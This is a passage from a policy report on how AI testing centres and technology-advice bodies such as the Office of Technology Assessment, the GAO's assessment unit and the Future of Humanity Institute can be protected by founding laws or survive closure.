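In 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would turn the AI institute into an arm's-length body. Two years later the institute was still a directorate of the technology department.

A British statute would probably offer less protection than an American one. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally repeal a law that its opponents passed. Lewis cites the political scientists Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argue that formal protections are weak in parliamentary systems with two main parties. Governments there protect a policy better by spreading its benefits widely and helping the people who gain from it to organise.

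But a founding law can delay a closure. Repealing the Danish board's law took about seven months, long enough for the board to negotiate its conversion into a foundation. A directorate inside a ministry would not have that time.

The EU AI Office has a different kind of legal protection, which secures its work more than the office itself. The European Commission created the office by its own decision in 2024, and could presumably reorganise it in the same way. But the EU's AI Act gives the Commission the job of supervising makers of general-purpose AI models, so the Commission would still need people to do that job if it dissolved the office.

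### Which clause answers which threat

How well a founding law protects an institution depends on its particular clauses. A statute that merely says an institution shall exist does little against most of the problems in the record. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress established the National Science Board in a 1950 act and required it to report to the president and Congress. The president still dismissed all its members in April 2026.

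| Clause | Threat it answers | In the House bill? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director | Replacement whenever a new minister arrives | No | Means little if the minister can dismiss the director early |
| Removal only for cause, such as misconduct | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | No | Courts may refuse to enforce it |
| Duty to publish | Officials holding back results | No, the director "may" publish | Needs exceptions for security |
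| Money for several years | One hostile budget vote | No, only permission to spend | A later legislature can cancel it |
| A place in White House talks on AI policy | Officials ignoring the tests | Yes | Nobody has to take the advice |

The first two clauses work best together, because a five-year term does little for a director who has no protection from dismissal. Under the House bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no stated term and no limit on dismissal. The bill would therefore not have protected Collin Burns, who lost the job within days.

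American courts may strike down a law that protects a director from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court did so for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a powerful regulator. Judges might be more willing to allow such protection for a director who is appointed by a minister and regulates nobody, but a founder can't count on that. Fixed terms give limited protection even when presidents respect them. Lewis cites a study of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms, which found that presidents gained control through new appointments in about two years on average.

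A duty to publish would address the US centre's actual troubles more directly. If the centre had had this duty in June 2026, the officials who paused its reports would have been asking it to break the law, and Congress would have had a specific breach to investigate. The duty would need exceptions for details that might help an attacker. To stop those exceptions from covering everything, the law could require the centre to tell Congress how many evaluations it had withheld and why.

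The House bill is much weaker. The director would decide what to publish, and the centre would need a company's consent before publishing anything the company had supplied. The director would have to follow NIST's normal review procedures for publications, but only where he or she thought this practicable. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, which could reveal a decline in staff even if test results stayed secret.

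The Office of Technology Assessment most needed a clause guaranteeing it money for several years. If Congress had already funded it up to 1998, its opponents in 1995 would have had to take back money the office already had, and its supporters would have had longer to organise. A majority determined to close the office could still have cancelled the money. The House bill permits six years of spending, but the centre would have to ask for the money every year.

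The bill gives the centre more protection against being ignored. The director would have a right to join any interagency discussions on AI policy that the White House convenes, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, these powers might have brought the centre's test results into the first discussions, though officials could still have disregarded them.

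### The case for waiting

An early law can lock in a poor design, because changing a US law takes both chambers of Congress and the president, while a director can correct an internal rule in a week. The 1972 Act, for example, gave ordinary members of Congress no way to order a study from the Office of Technology Assessment. That rule probably seemed sensible when Congress worried about a flood of requests or an office that chose its own causes, but it left the office with few users in 1995.

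The centre's task is much less settled than the office's was. Its priorities have changed at least once in three years, and the models it tests change every few months. The bill's sponsor could not say how much money or how many experts the centre needs. If Congress passes the current version and then loses interest, the centre could be left with a limit of 15 specially paid experts when it needs 100. Allowing changes on the House floor could also attract amendments that have little to do with testing, including the ban on state laws.

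The bill handles some of this uncertainty well. It lets officials define the AI systems it covers and update that definition, and it allows a study of whether the centre should become a separate agency. Its sunset clause would also force Congress to look at the design again, but it would put the centre at risk if Congress did nothing. After five years, an opponent would only need to stop Congress from renewing the law, whereas at present they have to persuade the administration to close the centre.

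Waiting is also risky, because support may not last and the centre may soon have to work for a president who distrusts what it did under the last one. A short law would reduce both risks. It could settle the centre's existence, its duty to publish and its director's protection from dismissal, which a hostile official would most want to change. Pay, staff numbers and testing methods are better left to people who can correct them quickly.

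## Does the work continue when the institution closes?

A founding law or an endowment is worth the trouble only if closure would destroy something valuable. Sandberg regrets the end of the Future of Humanity Institute but credits it with "great fitness in propagating successors". Taken further, his view suggests that preserving the work matters more than preserving the institution. Researchers find new employers, their methods are already published, and a good question attracts people wherever they work.

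But an institution's staff cannot take its reputation with them to new jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) estimates that the Office of Technology Assessment needed most of a decade to earn both parties' trust. In the early years, members of its board had their own aides working inside the office, and appropriators cut its budget. The board later gave up choosing staff and advisory panels, and by 1988 an Associated Press headline was calling the office a "nonpartisan player".

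### Technology advice for Congress after 1995

According to the Congressional Research Service, those who called the office redundant in 1995 suggested that universities, the National Academies, the research service itself or the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) could take over its work.

None of these filled the gap immediately. The research service kept to quick analyses by its own experts, and the Academies mostly served the federal agencies that paid them, according to Physics Today. The GAO started doing technology assessments only in 2002, at Congress's direction. It produced 16 by the end of 2019, less than one a year.

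In January 2019 the GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics unit with 49 analysts and a plan for 140. The unit had 166 staff at the end of fiscal 2024, with 175 planned for a year later, according to *Science and Technology* (2025), the GAO's account of the unit for Congress.

| | Office of Technology Assessment | The GAO's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Legal limit of 143; about 190 in later budget documents | 166 in 2024 |
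| Share with doctorates | 58 per cent | About 25 per cent |
| Publications | About 750 in 23 years | 32 assessments and 53 two-page briefings from 2019 to February 2025 |
| Who is in charge | A board of twelve members of Congress | The head of the GAO |
| Founding law | The 1972 Act | None of its own |

Congress now has about as many people doing this work as it did before the closure, but the unit didn't pass the old office's legal limit on staff until fiscal 2023, about 28 years later. The unit also publishes less. It produced about 14 items a year, even counting the briefings, compared with about 33 at the old office. This comparison is rough because both totals mix long studies with short papers. The unit's staff also have other duties, and in 2024 they contributed to 212 GAO reports and gave more than 90 technical consultations.

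In some ways the successor improves on the old office, which was slow and worked mainly for committees. The GAO's experts advise individual members' offices, sometimes within 24 hours, and they once spent six months helping a committee's staff with several AI bills. The unit also keeps the old office's method of setting out policy options in its assessments and having outside experts review them.

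The GAO says it has "substantially closed" the gaps that a 2019 review found in Congress's scientific advice, but that is its own assessment. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments, carried out the review and, according to Physics Today, found differing opinions on whether the GAO's assessments were as good as the old office's. Michael McCord, one of the reviewers, said the GAO is designed to look backwards, as auditors do. In 2022 a critic called the GAO's research "glacial". Its chief scientist replied in The Hill that the team had tripled in three years, which addresses concerns about expertise more than speed.

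The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argues that Congress still knows too little about AI, and that lobbyists for AI companies are filling the gap with their own draft bills. The federation wants the OTA back, so it has a reason to stress how little Congress knows. Members can get advice from the GAO if they ask, but the at least 67 consultations it gave on AI in 2023 and 2024 are not many for a Congress of 535 people.

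The unit is also exposed to the GAO's budget problems. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 per cent cut to the GAO, according to CSRL's *OTA*. The final budget was flat, but costs kept rising. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told senators that under the GAO's own request it would have 10.2 per cent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. More than 120 employees took early retirement or a payment to leave in the first round of offers, FedScoop reports. If the unit shrank at the same rate as the GAO, it would have about 149 people. The unit had finished or started 44 assessments between 2019 and April 2026, so the work was continuing.

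### Attempts to reopen the old office

Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, spent ten years trying to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Supporters came closer in 2019, when the House approved $6 million for it, but the final law dropped that money and added $40 million to the GAO's budget, partly for more science staff.

Physics Today blames this defeat largely on the 2019 review, which recommended strengthening the existing agencies and creating a small science adviser's office. The reviewers told Congress that they had not evaluated a revival, because Congress had been building up the GAO's capacity since 2002. McCord said they also gave weight to Congress having managed without the office for 25 years. The GAO's 16 reports had replaced only a small part of the old office's work, but they helped make a revival look unnecessary. A weak successor may therefore hurt a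 closed institution's chances of returning more than no successor would.

Members of Congress kept introducing bills to revive the office. A bipartisan bill from September 2019 would have made it more open and had it coordinate with the GAO (ExecutiveGov). Supporters introduced a bill again in February 2022 (Falls Church News-Press, *Beyer Reintroduces Tech Improvement Act*, 2022) and once more in July 2023, this time with a Senate sponsor (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Reps. Foster, Takano, Casten, Beyer, and Sen. Luján Lead Effort to Modernize*, 2023). None of these bills became law.

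In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million for the office, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). In their letter, Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) recalled that a committee had approved funding for it by voice vote, but that the final law had left the funding out.

The latest bill, from the last week of October 2026, would rebuild the office as the Congressional Office of Technology (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Mark Takano, a California Democrat, leads it, and its one Republican sponsor is Jay Obernolte, who also wants to establish the US centre in law. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which should give members more reason to use it, but the bill provides no money. The bill also suggests staffing the office with scientists on leave from other jobs for up to a year. They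 would bring fresh knowledge but leave just as they were getting to know the committees, so the office would also need some permanent staff to build trust and institutional memory.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, has drafted two alternatives. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would give the GAO's unit a founding law and $13.4 million a year. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science adviser's office like the one the 2019 review proposed. In July 2026 both drafts still needed sponsors. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, from Harvard's Ash Center, favours both a stronger GAO unit and a revived office, each with its own specialities. Without a clear division of work, though, the two bodies would invite the charge of duplication that helped to close the first office.

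### Where the Future of Humanity Institute's people and questions went

The Future of Humanity Institute left many more successors than the congressional office, but the main ones were running well before it closed:

| Group | Connection with the institute | Start |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Grew partly out of a blog that the institute helped to start | Blog in 2006, forum later |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | The institute's administrator became its first executive director | 2012 |
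| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Began as one of several related AI projects | 2016 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Was the institute's largest team | Independent in 2021 |
| AI Objectives Institute | Sandberg helped to start it | By November 2021 |

The best-known careers follow the same pattern. Dafoe, Leike and Leung had all moved to AI companies before April 2024. Accounts of former staff are less likely to include people who left the field, so these careers probably make the dispersal look more successful than it was. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement says former staff will continue their research in Oxford and elsewhere, but it does not give their new posts.

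The closure therefore cannot explain most of this growth. The hiring freeze that began in 2020 explains some of it, because it pushed out senior researchers and a group of younger ones who, according to Sandberg, have since "gone on to great things". AI companies, governments and donors were spending more on AI risk at the time, so researchers who left Oxford could find other employers interested in the same questions. The staff of the Office of Technology Assessment mainly served Congress, and when Congress stopped paying, nobody else had much reason to fund that advice.

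Some of the institute's research moved to other institutions more successfully than the rest. Its work on AI safety now continues at many organisations. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's research on which jobs computers might take over, known for an estimate that 47 per cent could be at risk, continued at another Oxford programme. The institute had already wound down most of its research on human enhancement around 2010, because it expected the subject to matter less than AI and other catastrophic risks.

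Research with no obvious funder was more at risk from the closure. Sandberg's Grand Futures programme studied the physical limits on what a spacefaring civilisation could achieve, and he had not yet published the book that was to contain most of its results. The institute had begun a programme on whether AI systems might be conscious only in its last few years, though the subject has since become less obscure. The institute's own training schemes could not continue without it. They had given young researchers two years to explore and had supported Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

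The institute's way of working may be the hardest thing to transfer. One member told Sandberg that it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator who copied the organisation chart would be building a "cargo cult". The member also thought the culture had already spread to other groups. If so, a new institute could draw on people who know it, but money and a building alone would not be enough to found one.

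If an AI testing centre closed, more of its work would probably be lost than if a philosophy institute closed. Its staff could find work easily, and anyone could keep using its published methods and free software. But its agreements for testing unreleased models are with the government, and much of what it has learned is confidential. A successor would have to negotiate access again, and might not know which dangers the old centre had already found.

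### Planned endings

If much of the work can move, an institution could plan its own closure. A known closing date gives staff time to find jobs and managers time to find others to take on the archive and unfinished projects. Closing also frees money for newer groups. Sandberg sees a real risk that organisations "lose their mission and become self-perpetuating users of resources".

The Future of Humanity Institute ended one of its own projects in roughly this way. Between 2013 and 2016, the insurer Amlin gave it £0.9 million to study the risk that many insurers could make the same mistake because they rely on the same imperfect models of catastrophes. In 2015, the team produced a system for scoring this risk. The subject was never a natural fit for the institute, which later passed the research to a collaboration with another Oxford institute, the Institute for New Economic Thinking. By then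 the scoring system was finished, the recipient was willing to take the work, and the Future of Humanity Institute was still open to arrange the handover.

The institute itself closed in a much less orderly way. Its closing statement directs readers to the Internet Archive for old versions of the website, which staff could no longer update. The Office of Technology Assessment's publications were better preserved. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* notes that the federation has kept them online for decades, and Princeton University holds them too. Archives keep past work available, but they don't replace staff who can brief a committee on a new technology.

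The main difficulty with a fixed term is choosing its length. Oxford set up the Future of Humanity Institute for three years. If it had closed on schedule in 2008, Bostrom would not yet have begun the book that became *Superintelligence*. A ten-year term would have ended in 2015, two years before the institute started its AI governance team. The Office of Technology Assessment was in trouble after five years but widely respected after fifteen. It seems safer to put time limits on projects and keep the institution open, as the Future of Humanity Institute did when it stopped working on human enhancement.

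But an institution that stays open has to keep pleasing whoever can close it, and its leaders may start to avoid unwelcome findings. Fear of "sudden death" made the Flemish institute more cautious in public debates. An institution can also survive without such caution. The Office of Technology Assessment refused a Pentagon request to withdraw its 1984 paper on missile defence and lasted another eleven years, although some Republicans never forgave it.

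A fixed term would encourage frankness only if nobody could renew it. NSCEB's draft law for the GAO's unit would last ten years, after which Congress would consider extending it, so the unit's leaders would have most reason to avoid offending Congress as the decision approached. The head of the GAO and the unit's director would each report on its performance and recommend renewal or changes. Neither is likely to suggest closing it, so Congress would also need an outside evaluation. A term without renewal would remove the need to please legislators, but staff would still need new jobs, perhaps at the agencies or companies they had been assessing.
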